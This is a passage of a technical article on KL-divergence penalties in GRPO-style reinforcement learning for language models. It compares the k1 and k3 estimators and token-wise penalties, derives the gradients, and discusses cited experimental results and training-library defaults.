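| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

A relative gain of 6.21% would raise a score of 50% to about 53%. Each model gained most where the other gained least, so the results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar subjects.

The comparison also does not show why k1 scored higher. The same $\beta$ restrains the policy by different amounts under the two penalties, and in these experiments a larger $\beta$ lowered the scores with either one. k3 may therefore have scored lower because it restrained the policy more, even if its gradient direction was just as good. On Qwen, the k3 runs had a lower forward KL from the reference, and the k1 runs had lower entropy, meaning that they concentrated more on particular answers. Both measurements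 fit this explanation, but Shah and colleagues say that they do not directly explain the gap. Tuning $\beta$ separately for each penalty, or comparing the models at equal reverse KL, would be a fairer test.

They also trained Qwen with k3 in both the reward and the loss, as they had with k1. This keeps GRPO's estimate and restores the missing part of its gradient. The model scored higher than with k3 in the loss alone, and it scored highest of all the configurations on the science tests. This comparison is better evidence against GRPO's version because the estimate is the same, although restoring the missing part may also change how strongly the penalty constrains the policy.

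### A bug or a design choice

Tang and Munos call GRPO's penalty "a *bug* rather than a design". The original GRPO paper supports their view that the penalty was unintended, since it uses k3 because k3 is an unbiased estimate of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. That reason doesn't call for the forward KL, whose gradient appears only because the software differentiates k3's noise-reducing term.

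Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the KL as a choice for the designer. They derive a loss with the correct gradient for each direction, and they also cover "unnormalised" divergences, which apply to weights that need not sum to one. They show that the average of k3 is the unnormalised reverse KL,

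$$\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\sum_y\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)-\pi(y)\big).$$

This does not justify GRPO's penalty, because it concerns only the value of k3. A language model's probabilities always sum to one, so the second sum is zero and so is its gradient. The unnormalised reverse KL therefore has the same gradient as the ordinary reverse KL. On fresh samples, the loss that Zhang and colleagues derive for the unnormalised KL has the same expected gradient as putting k1 in the reward.

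Zhang and colleagues also point out that GRPO's KL term lacks an importance weight, and their conference slides from April 2026 call the resulting gradient a biased estimate of the intended one. Both groups agree that GRPO's gradient does not match its stated objective. It remains open whether the forward KL is a good penalty when chosen deliberately.

Zhang and colleagues' results do not consistently favour either direction. They trained Qwen3-4B with correct losses for both and tested it on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With one style of loss, the forward KL had a final score of 59.1% on the 2024 problems and 48.3% on the 2025 problems, while the reverse KL had 57.1% and 50.7%. Each year has only 30 problems, so differences of two points mean little. Zhang and colleagues also updated the reference during training, which makes the direction of the KL less important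 than in a long run with a fixed reference.

### Collapse under either penalty

The usual argument for the forward KL is that it keeps answers diverse. Textbooks call the reverse KL "mode-seeking", because it settles on a few likely answers, and the forward KL "mass-covering". GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) dispute this for reward training in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026). They argue that under common settings, such as a weak penalty and equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum tends to concentrate on a few answers with either KL. If they are right, correcting GRPO's gradient would not prevent collapse, because the intended objective also favours it.

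This follows from the formulas for the two optima, in which answers with equal rewards keep the same proportions as in the reference. If the reference gives one correct answer probability 0.18 and another 0.02, the first remains nine times as likely as the second at both optima, for any $\beta$. Neither penalty therefore makes the rarer answer more likely relative to the more common one.

Small differences in reward can make the forward KL concentrate more. Take three answers with $\beta=0.05$:

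| Reward | Reference | Intended optimum | Forward-KL optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.913 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| 0 | 0.8 | about $10^{-8}$ | 0.040 |

The forward KL covers more answers, but the extra coverage goes to the worthless one. It gives the good second-best answer less than half the probability that the intended objective would.

However, these optima cannot explain every loss of diversity. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, both optima make each correct answer at least as likely as it was under the reference. The trained model should then be at least as likely as the reference to find a correct answer in several attempts. Studies have reported trained models doing worse on this measure, which must have another cause, such as noisy sampling or the parameters that different answers and prompts share.

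Researchers disagree on the remedy. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the field has concentrated on the reverse KL and neglected other divergences that could preserve diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose MARA, a modified objective meant to cover all high-reward answers evenly. They report that it works with either direction of the KL, and that both directions fail without it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term, with the KL penalty only opposing it, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability.

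*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) also changes the reward term. It keeps the reverse KL but rewards the policy for solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. The optimum has the same form as $\pi^*$, with a larger effective $\beta$ on easy problems. For $q=0.2$, $\beta=0.1$ and $k=8$, the good answer's probability is about 0.45 instead of 0.9998. This stops training from further raising the success rate on problems that the model already solves often enough, but the correct answers stay in the same proportions to one another as under the reference.

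### What training libraries do by default

Several libraries now turn off GRPO's KL penalty by default. In June 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gave the default for TRL, a widely used library for this kind of training, as $\beta=0$. It cites studies that found GRPO works without the penalty. Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* gave the same default in May 2026 and notes that it saves memory because the software doesn't have to load a reference model. Setting $\beta=0$ also avoids the wrong gradient, but only by removing the penalty. The smaller library EasyDeL still defaulted to the original $\beta=0.04$ in July 2026.

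People don't always use the default. An example in TRL's documentation from August 2026, which follows the recipe of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, sets $\beta=0.001$. If this were a forward-KL penalty on whole answers and $q$ were 0.2, the optimal policy would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.0008. An error that small would rarely matter, though a penalty this weak would have little effect over a short run.

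Users can get the intended penalty by putting k1 in the reward, and Shah and colleagues list the settings that do this in three other libraries. In VeRL, they are `algorithm.use_kl_in_reward=True` and `algorithm.kl_penalty="kl"`. SkyRL has similar options, and in OpenRLHF the user selects k1 and leaves the KL loss off. A fourth library, Prime-RL, appears to have removed its KL loss.

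## GRPO's KL estimate placed in the reward

GRPO's KL penalty has the intended effect if it is moved into the reward and estimated with k1 instead of k3. *What Broke & Why* condenses this advice to "put the KL in the reward, not the loss", where "the KL" refers to the k1 estimate. If a user moves the penalty but keeps k3, the expected update can push the policy away from the reference, and language models trained this way have collapsed.

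### The gradient of a difference

The average of k3 is the reverse KL, so its full gradient is the correct one, but k3 in the reward computes only the score-function part. The other part, which k3 in the loss computes, is the gradient of the forward KL for whole answers. Subtracting it from the full gradient leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[k_3(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\nabla\Big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)\Big].$$

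An appendix of *A Comedy of Estimators* derives the same minus sign for k3 computed at every token, but does not work out the objective that training then climbs. For whole answers it follows directly:

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

The objective $J_R$ has no maximum. As the policy's probability of any one answer that the reference can give approaches zero, the forward KL goes to infinity while the reverse KL stays finite, so $J_R$ grows without bound, whatever that answer's reward and however small $\beta$ is.

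### Why rare answers become rarer

A penalty in the reward works by comparison. Training moves probability from answers with a large penalty to answers with a small one, so a penalty that holds the policy near the reference must be larger for answers that have become too common than for answers that have become too rare. k1 has this property because it is negative for answers that are too rare, and subtracting a negative number raises their reward. k3 does not:

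| Answer's probability relative to the reference | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −2.30 | 6.70 |
| Half | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| Double | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Ten times | 2.30 | 1.40 |

Because k3 is never negative, when the policy samples an answer that has become too rare, k3 penalises it. The penalty makes the answer rarer, which makes the next penalty larger.

The two-answer problem shows this when the reward is set to zero, leaving only the penalty. Suppose the reference gives the first answer probability 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.15. Then k3 is 0.046 for the first answer and 0.002 for the second. Because the first answer is penalized more, training shifts probability from it to the second, and its probability falls further below 0.2.

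The next table gives the penalty's average push on $\theta$, divided by $\beta$. A positive push makes the first answer more likely.

| Policy's probability | Correct push | Push with k3 in the reward | Direction with k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.074 | −0.076 | Away from 0.2 |
| 0.15 | +0.044 | −0.006 | Away from 0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.054 | −0.004 | Towards 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.347 | −0.047 | Towards 0.2 |
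| 0.9 | −0.323 | +0.377 | Away from 0.2 |

The penalty drives the first answer's probability to 0 if it is below its reference value of 0.2, and to 1 if it is above about 0.66. In between, the penalty still pulls the policy back toward the reference, but at 0.5 the pull has only 13% of the correct strength. The reference is not a stable rest point, because once a noisy step takes the probability below 0.2, the average update never brings it back.

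Suppose the first answer earns its usual reward of 1 and $\beta=0.5$. The reward's push is $p(1-p)$, which shrinks toward 0 as the answer becomes rare, while the penalty's push approaches $-0.2\beta$. The two pushes cancel when the answer's probability is about 0.044. If the probability starts below that, training drives it to 0 despite the reward, and if it starts above, training drives it to 1. A run that starts at the reference would end up giving only the first answer and would score well, even though the intended probability is 0.649.

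With more answers, the update can fail in many more cases. Suppose the policy can adjust each answer's probability freely, and two answers are both less likely than under the reference. If a small disturbance moves some probability from one to the other, k3 rises for the answer that lost probability and falls for the one that gained it, so the next update widens the gap. A policy with two or more answers below their reference probabilities therefore can't be a stable rest point unless one of them has already vanished. Reward training of a language model normally makes some answers more likely and very many others less likely, so it can't reach a stable policy without driving some answers' probabilities to zero. These can include correct answers, for instance if noise or shared parameters have already made them less likely.

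### No restoring force near the reference

Fine-tuning usually starts at the reference, where k3 is zero for every answer and the penalty has no effect. As the policy moves away, a correct penalty pulls it back with a force proportional to the displacement. With k3 in the reward, that force is missing. For a small displacement $\delta$ of the parameters, both divergences are approximately $\tfrac12\delta^\top F\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix at the reference, so these terms cancel in the difference. Only terms of third order and higher remain. In the two-answer problem, the leading term is

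$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)\approx\frac{1-2q}{6q^2(1-q)^2}\,(p-q)^3.$$

A cube changes sign at zero, so for $q=0.2$ the hidden penalty is positive just above the reference and negative just below it. At $p=0.15$, the reverse KL is 0.0084 and the forward KL 0.0090, which makes the penalty slightly negative. (If $q$ is exactly one half, the cubic term vanishes too, and the reference repels the policy on both sides.)

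The penalty's push is tiny near the reference. At $p=0.19$ it is about one fiftieth as strong as it should be, and it points in the wrong direction. A run should therefore begin much like one without a penalty, and fail only after the reward or noise has moved the policy some distance from the reference.

### Collapse in language models

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with k3 in the reward, using the same MATH set-up as in their other runs. Both models collapsed, completely or partly, at every $\beta$ they tried from 0.05 to 1. Making several updates from each batch worsened the instability.

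They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on CodeIO, a code-reasoning task in which the model must predict a program's outputs from its inputs, or the reverse, without running it. This run used 15,000 generated problems, four answers per problem and $\beta=0.1$. Both k3 in the reward and k1 in the loss tended to lower performance, and training without a KL penalty worked best.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the collapse may come from the "high bias and variance" of the gradient. They measured both in a small model of binary sequences, where the exact KL and its gradient have closed-form expressions. The probability that the next symbol is a one is $\sigma(a+bc)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is the number of ones so far. The policy and the reference each have their own $a$ and $b$. For each estimate and placement, they drew 1,000 sequences from the policy, computed the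 gradient, and repeated this 200 times. Only k1 in the reward had low bias. The k3 estimate had high bias and high variance in both placements, with the highest bias in the reward.

These measurements don't explain which runs fail, because k3 in the loss also had high bias and variance in the small model but trained both language models stably. The direction of the bias, however, differs between the two placements of k3. In the loss, the forward-KL gradient pulls the policy towards the reference. In the reward, that gradient has a minus sign, so it cancels the pull back to the reference when the policy is near it and overwhelms that pull when the policy is further away.

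The failure at every $\beta$ also fits the derivation. Reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.05 makes the penalty's bias and noise twenty times smaller at any given policy, but the hidden objective remains unbounded. In the two-answer problem with $q=0.2$, this reduction only lowers the threshold below which the good answer's probability falls toward zero, from about 0.063 to 0.008.

Variance probably still contributes, because the runaway increases it. Suppose an answer's probability has fallen from 0.2 under the reference to 0.001 under the policy. The policy rarely samples it, but when it does, k3 is about 194. Even at $\beta=0.05$, this subtracts 9.7 from a reward that is at most 1, so a single such sample could dominate a batch.

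A direct test would start the policy slightly away from the reference, set the reward to zero and use very large batches. If noise alone causes the collapse, the larger batches should prevent it. If the sign of the bias causes it, the policy should still drift away from the reference, and the answers that lose probability should mostly be ones that were already less likely under the policy than under the reference.

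### Putting the estimate in both places

The missing part of the gradient is easy to restore. If the samples come from the current policy, subtracting $\beta k_3$ from the reward and also adding $\beta k_3$ to the loss gives both parts. For a whole answer, the ratios cancel in every sample:

$$k_3\,\nabla\log\pi+\nabla k_3=\left(k_3+1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right)\nabla\log\pi=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi.$$

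The repaired update is exactly the one produced by putting k1 in the reward. The repair is therefore correct, but for whole answers it has no advantage over that simpler method. k3 is a less noisy estimate of the KL, but using it does not make the gradient less noisy.

*EMA Policy Gradient* achieves the same cancellation with a single loss term. It multiplies k3 by the policy's probability divided by a copy of itself that the software treats as a constant. This ratio always equals 1, so the value of k3 doesn't change, but differentiating the ratio adds the missing score-function part of the gradient.

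Using both placements gives the correct gradient only for an estimate whose average is the KL. That excludes k2, which needs the loss alone.

The two parts must also have the same scale. GRPO's division by the spread of rewards rescales only the part in the reward. If the spread is 0.5, the reward part doubles, and the combined penalty becomes

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi).$$

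The forward KL again has the wrong sign, and the penalty again has no lower bound, although the penalty now behaves like the correct one near the reference policy. The repair would therefore be unsafe in standard GRPO unless the programmer rescaled the loss term to match.

Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in their Qwen runs that put the KL estimate in both the reward and the loss, because their leave-one-out baseline does not rescale rewards. During the 150 steps at $\beta=0.1$, the three configurations with the correct gradient (k1 in the reward, k1 in both places and k3 in both places) had similar accuracy on the MATH test problems, and all beat k3 in the loss alone. All three also beat k3 in the loss alone in the final evaluations, where k1 in the reward did best on mathematics.

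The test also helps to separate bias from variance as causes of the collapse. The same model had collapsed at the same $\beta$ with k3 in the reward alone. The added loss term corrects the bias but leaves most of the noise, because these runs computed k3 at every token. The reward part multiplies each token's k3 by the score functions of that token and of others. The loss part cancels the large ratio only in the product with the token's own score function, so most of the noisy products remain in an answer of several hundred tokens. Training still worked, which suggests that bias was the main cause, though the evidence comes from one model at one penalty strength over a fairly short run.

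## Penalties computed token by token

The gradients in the last three sections treat a whole answer as one choice. Recipes that put the KL penalty in the loss usually compute it at every token and add up the results. Even if the gradient at each token is right, the sum is not the gradient of the KL between whole answers, because it leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones. In general, the sum is not the gradient of any function. Training can still converge, but the policy too often starts answers that later depart far from the reference.

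### The gradient for a sequence of tokens

Let $h_t$ be the prefix at step $t$, meaning the prompt and all tokens before $y_t$, and let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio of the token itself:

$$\ell_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t|h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t|h_t)}.$$

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the $\ell_t$. With the prefix fixed, the average of $\ell_t$ over the next token is the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions, written $K(h_t)$. The KL between whole answers is therefore an expected sum of per-token KLs:

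$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\ell_t\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t K(h_t)\Big].$$

For a whole answer, the gradient of the reverse KL is the average of k1 times the score function. Both are now sums over tokens:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\Big(\sum_u\ell_u\Big)\Big(\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t|h_t)\Big)\Big].$$

Almost half of the products average to zero. If token $u$ comes before token $t$, the prefix $h_t$ already fixes $\ell_u$, and the score function of $y_t$ averages to zero for any fixed prefix. This leaves

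$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\ell_t+\sum_{u>t}\ell_u\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t|h_t)\Big].$$

The full gradient penalizes each token for its own log-ratio and the log-ratios of all later tokens, because choosing a different token changes which prefixes the model reaches afterwards.

A token-wise loss keeps only the token's own term:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\ell_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t|h_t)\Big]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\nabla K(h_t)\Big].$$

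A more accurate per-token penalty does not restore the missing terms. Differentiating the exact $K(h_t)$ at each token gives the same incomplete update as differentiating k2, with less noise. k2 gives the full gradient if the software squares the log-ratio of the whole answer, as Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) note in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*. The whole answer's log-ratio is the sum of the tokens' log-ratios, so its square includes the products of different tokens' log-ratios, which a sum of per-token squares leaves out.

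*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the omission affects a wide family of penalties, including the KL. It occurs even when the samples come from the current policy. A token-wise loss in effect discounts the penalty with $\gamma=0$ while leaving the reward undiscounted.

The older PPO setup also penalises each token separately, but it avoids the problem by putting each token's log-ratio in the reward. At $\gamma=1$, the algorithm sums all later rewards when it evaluates a token, so the sum includes the penalties on later tokens.

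GRPO's k3 penalty adds a second error. At each token, its gradient is that of the forward KL between the next-token distributions, but the prefixes are sampled from the policy, whereas the forward KL between whole answers averages over prefixes sampled from the reference model. Tang and Munos conclude that applying k3 at every token does not produce even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole answers.

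### A proof with two tokens

Suppose the first token leads to branch $a$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to branch $b$. In branch $a$ the model chooses a second token, which is the good one with probability $s$. Branch $b$ ends immediately. Each choice has its own parameter, with $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta_1})$ and $s=1/(1+e^{-\theta_2})$. The KL between whole answers is

$$K_1(p)+p\,K_2(s),$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the KLs of the two choices. The token-wise update differentiates $K_1$ and $K_2$ but treats the factor $p$ as fixed:

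$$T=\Big(\frac{\partial K_1}{\partial\theta_1},\;p\,\frac{\partial K_2}{\partial\theta_2}\Big),\qquad \frac{\partial T_1}{\partial\theta_2}=0,\qquad \frac{\partial T_2}{\partial\theta_1}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial K_2}{\partial\theta_2}.$$

At $p=0.5$ and $s=0.9$, with a reference probability of 0.5 for the second choice, the two cross-derivatives are 0 and 0.049. They differ, so $T$ is not the gradient of any function. The reward's update is a gradient, so its cross-derivatives are equal, and adding it leaves the total's cross-derivatives unequal for every $\beta>0$.

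The full gradient has the extra term $p(1-p)K_2$ in its first entry. The derivative of this term with respect to $\theta_2$ is the same 0.049, which restores the symmetry.

### Where token-wise training ends

An example with rewards shows how the missing term affects the final policy. Let the reward be 0.5 on branch $b$. On branch $a$, let it be 1 after the good second token and 0 after the bad one. The reference policy gives each branch probability 0.5 and gives the good token probability 0.1 after branch $a$. Let $\beta=0.25$.

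Within branch $a$, there are no later tokens to ignore, so both methods give the same result. The odds of the good token rise by a factor of $e^4$, which gives it probability 0.86. The branch's average reward is then also 0.86, but its KL is 1.58, which becomes a penalty of 0.40 after multiplying by $\beta$. Its net value is 0.46, slightly less than the 0.5 from branch $b$.

The policy that maximizes the intended objective therefore takes $a$ with probability 0.46, slightly less often than $b$. The token-wise update leaves the later penalty out when it scores the first token, so it compares an average reward of 0.86 after $a$ with 0.5 after $b$, and it settles on taking $a$ with probability 0.81. The resulting policy earns a higher average reward than the optimal one (0.79 instead of 0.67), but its KL from the reference is twice as large (1.48 instead of 0.74). Its value under the intended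 objective is 0.42, compared with 0.48 for the optimal policy.

GRPO's penalty ends somewhere else again:

| Penalty | Probability of branch $a$ | Probability of the good token in $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL between whole answers (intended) | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| k2 or exact reverse KL at every token | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| k3 in the loss, whole answers | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| k3 in the loss, every token | 0.72 | 0.78 |

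The asymmetry causes no instability here. The update for the second token depends on the first only through the factor $p$, which affects how fast the second token's probability converges but not the value it converges to. That probability therefore settles at 0.86, after which the payoffs of the first token's two options are fixed. The same argument applies to an answer of any length, working backwards from the last token, provided every prefix has its own parameters. In a real network the prefixes share parameters, so convergence is no longer guaranteed.

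The error depends on how much the branches differ in later KL. If every first token led to the same later KL, the missing term would average to zero. Otherwise, for a given later policy, omitting the term multiplies the odds of one branch over another by $e$ to the power of their difference in later KL, which is $e^{1.58}$, or 4.9, in the example. Over an answer of several hundred tokens, a difference of 5 is small per token but changes the odds by a factor of 148.

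Retuning $\beta$ does not fix this. Raising it to about 0.53 brings the probability of the first choice back to 0.46, but lowers that of the good second token from 0.86 to 0.42. A larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty on every token, but the error affects only the tokens that lead to later divergence.

### Distillation from a 70B model

Tang and Munos also tried the full gradient in their distillation experiment, with the 70B model as the reference and the 8B model as the policy. They used the MATH training problems and four samples per gradient estimate, and measured success by the KL between whole answers.

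The simplest form of the full gradient multiplies the whole answer's log-ratio by the whole answer's score function, and even that reduced this KL faster than the best token-wise loss. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other answers in the batch as a baseline reduced the noise and made the KL fall faster still. So did dropping the products of each token's score function with earlier tokens' log-ratios, which are zero on average.

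If the small model could copy the large one exactly, that copy would be a stationary point for both methods, since every per-token KL is zero there. An 8B model presumably can't, so it also matters that the token-wise loss only improves the match at the prefixes the model reaches. The full gradient does this too, and it steers the model away from prefixes where it matches badly.

The experiment supports the derivation, but it used conditions that favour the full gradient. The two models began far apart, so the later penalties were large. The score was also the KL itself, which the full gradient descends, and a lower KL does not by itself show that the small model solves more problems.

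### The case for token-wise penalties

In *EMA Policy Gradient* (first version February 2026), Lunjun Zhang and Jimmy Ba recommend the opposite. They derive the same two gradients and acknowledge that the one for whole answers matches the stated objective. But they argue that it doesn't help in training for reasoning and tool use, where answers are long and rewards are reliable. For such training, they recommend computing the KL token by token and putting it in the loss.

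The full gradient is noisier, which partly supports this argument. Suppose the log-ratios of an answer's $T$ tokens vary independently around zero, all with the same spread. The token-wise penalty multiplies each token's score function by that token's log-ratio, while the full gradient multiplies it by the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. The variance of the full gradient is then about $T/2$ times as large. For a 1,000-token answer, that makes the variance about 500 times as large and the standard deviation about 22 times. Over a short run, that much extra noise could do more harm than the token-wise penalty's bias.

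Their experiments don't isolate this effect, however. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with the help of a search engine and averaged its scores over seven question sets:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| WARP | 10.6% |
| PPO | 30.3% |
| GRPO | 31.2% |
| GRPO with a moving reference | 34.8% |
| The same, with top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
| The same, with top-k reverse KL and an entropy term | 42.5% |
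| The same, with top-k forward KL | 42.3% |

*EMA Policy Gradient* presents the gap between WARP and the runs with a token-wise KL as evidence for token-wise penalties. WARP (Ramé et al., 2024) uses a KL computed over whole answers against a moving reference. But it is a separate training method, so its low score could come from other differences. PPO's score also makes it less likely that token-wise penalties explain the gap, if that run counted later penalties against each token, as PPO usually does.

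The rest of the table compares token-wise penalties. The moving reference is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's parameters. "Top-k" means that the software computes the exact KL over the 32 most likely next tokens and samples one more token to estimate the remainder. This gives an unbiased gradient of the per-token KL without storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Dropping the sampled remainder changed the average only from 42.3% to 42.2%.

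With top-k estimates, the forward KL did much better than the reverse KL until the entropy term, which moves probability from the 32 most likely tokens to the others, was added to the reverse KL. This suggests that diversity was the limiting factor. But the forward-KL run also used half the learning rate, so the runs differed in more than the choice of KL.

The moving reference also weakens the main objection to token-wise penalties. Training can settle only when the reference has caught up with the policy. The KL and its gradient, whether token-wise or full, are then zero at every prefix, so training can settle only where it could with the reward alone. Omitting later penalties therefore changes the path training takes, but not the policies where it can settle. In these experiments, the reference moved 1% of the way towards the policy every ten iterations. At that rate, it would take about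 690 iterations to close half the gap to a fixed policy. In a much shorter run, the penalty still acts much like one with a fixed reference.

The MATH runs by Shah and colleagues suggest the opposite, since k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. But the two setups also differed in the direction of the KL, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of later penalties either.

### Reducing the noise without dropping terms

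An estimate of the full gradient can be less noisy than the simple one. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard statistical technique that replaces part of a random estimate with its exact average. Here it replaces each sampled log-ratio $\ell_t$ with the exact per-token KL, $K(h_t)$. The model already computes a probability for every next token, so this takes little extra computation. The KL estimate remains unbiased and is never negative, and its variance can't increase.

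They tested it on GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning for positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 on average over 512 prompts:

| Estimate from one sample per prompt | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each sampled prefix | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The new estimate has about half the variance of k1. k3 had by far the highest variance, even though it should be less noisy than k1. This happened because a few answers were enormously more likely under the reference than under the policy. k3's average was also low, although it is unbiased in theory. Amini and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems with the extreme probability ratios of those answers.

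Differentiating this estimate directly would only produce the token-wise update again, so Amini and colleagues derive the gradient separately and keep the term for the prefix:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\Big(\nabla K(h_t)+K(h_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(h_t)\Big)\Big],$$

where $\pi(h_t)$ is the probability that the policy produces the tokens in the prefix. In the two-token example, the prefix term supplies exactly the missing $p(1-p)K_2$.

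They then trained GPT-2 to write positive reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Over five runs with each estimate, sampled log-ratios gave widely varying results, while exact per-token KLs consistently gave high reward with a moderate KL. They also trained 18 models with each estimate, at values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and looked for the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. Exact per-token KLs produced 76% of these models, and 95% of those with a KL below 5.

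Both methods in this comparison estimate the full gradient, so the gain comes only from lower noise. A recipe can therefore cut noise without ignoring later tokens, which bears on Zhang and Ba's argument. But the film reviews were short, and the choice of prefixes still adds some noise, which could dominate in a reasoning trace of thousands of tokens.

### Adding later penalties to GRPO

Yao and colleagues restore the missing terms in GRPO itself. Their method, FRPO, computes GRPO's usual advantage $A$ from the rewards and then subtracts from each token's advantage its own log-ratio and all later ones:

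$$A_t=A-\beta\sum_{u\ge t}\ell_u.$$

The software already computes the log-ratios, so the change is a running sum of them from the end of the answer backwards, which takes about ten lines of code. The subtraction comes after GRPO rescales the rewards, so the rescaling does not change the penalty's strength.

They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the scores were:

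| Model | No penalty | Penalty in the loss, token by token | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| 4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| 30B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

On the largest model, FRPO was best on all six tests, and the policy kept a higher entropy. On the 4B model, the token-wise penalty was best on four of the six, including both years of AIME, where it led by 5 and 9 points. The results therefore don't show a consistent advantage for the full gradient. The reported error margins come from resampling the answers of each trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs.

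This is still a closer comparison than the one with WARP, since the training algorithm is always GRPO. But if the token-wise runs used k3, as GRPO normally does, FRPO changes the direction of the KL as well as adding the later terms, and either change could explain the improvement on the 30B model.

FRPO uses k1 by default because k3 is never negative, so it can only penalise. For the later tokens, either estimate gives the right expected gradient, since both average to the per-token KL and neither is differentiated. Only the token's own term must be k1, for the same reason that k3 fails in the reward for whole answers. On the 1.7B model, the k3 version scored 52.4 on average, almost the same as the k1 version.

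Yao and colleagues also tried to offset k3's constant sign with a baseline, which lowered the average to 47.9. For each token, they subtracted the batch's average per-token KL multiplied by the number of tokens still to come in that answer. They attribute the poor result to the baseline being too coarse. A more basic problem is that a baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if it does not depend on the token being judged. The remaining length does depend on that token, since some tokens lead to longer answers than others. Subtracting this baseline from the penalty therefore gives the policy a small bonus for every further token it writes.

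## Penalties computed on samples from another policy

In language-model training, the samples rarely come from exactly the policy being updated, and a penalty that is correct on fresh samples can be wrong on samples from another policy. Multiplying each sample's term by an importance weight corrects for the difference. GRPO applies this weight to the reward but not to the KL penalty. Applying it to the penalty and differentiating the weight would also restore the part of the penalty's gradient that GRPO omits even on fresh samples.

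### Why samples are off-policy

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open-weight model, names two sources of mismatch. One is reusing a batch for several updates. The other is the software that generates the answers, which is optimised for speed and differs in detail from the training software, so the same parameters can give slightly different probabilities in the two programs.

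Asynchronous training makes the samples even older. It saves time by generating new answers while the optimiser processes earlier ones, so the optimiser may use an answer many updates after it was generated.

### Correcting an average

Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the samples and $\pi$ the current policy. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu(y)$ turns an average over one into an average over the other:

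$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f(y)]=\sum_y\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,f(y)=\mathbb{E}_\mu[w(y)\,f(y)],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}.$$

Suppose good answers had probability 0.6 under the older policy and have probability 0.8 under the current one. Good answers then get a weight of 1.33 and bad ones a weight of 0.5, which makes up for the older policy producing too few good answers and too many bad ones. The correction works only if $\mu$ can produce every answer that $\pi$ can.

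For whole answers and without clipping, GRPO maximises the average over $\mu$ of

$$w(y)\,A(y)-\beta\,k_3(y),$$

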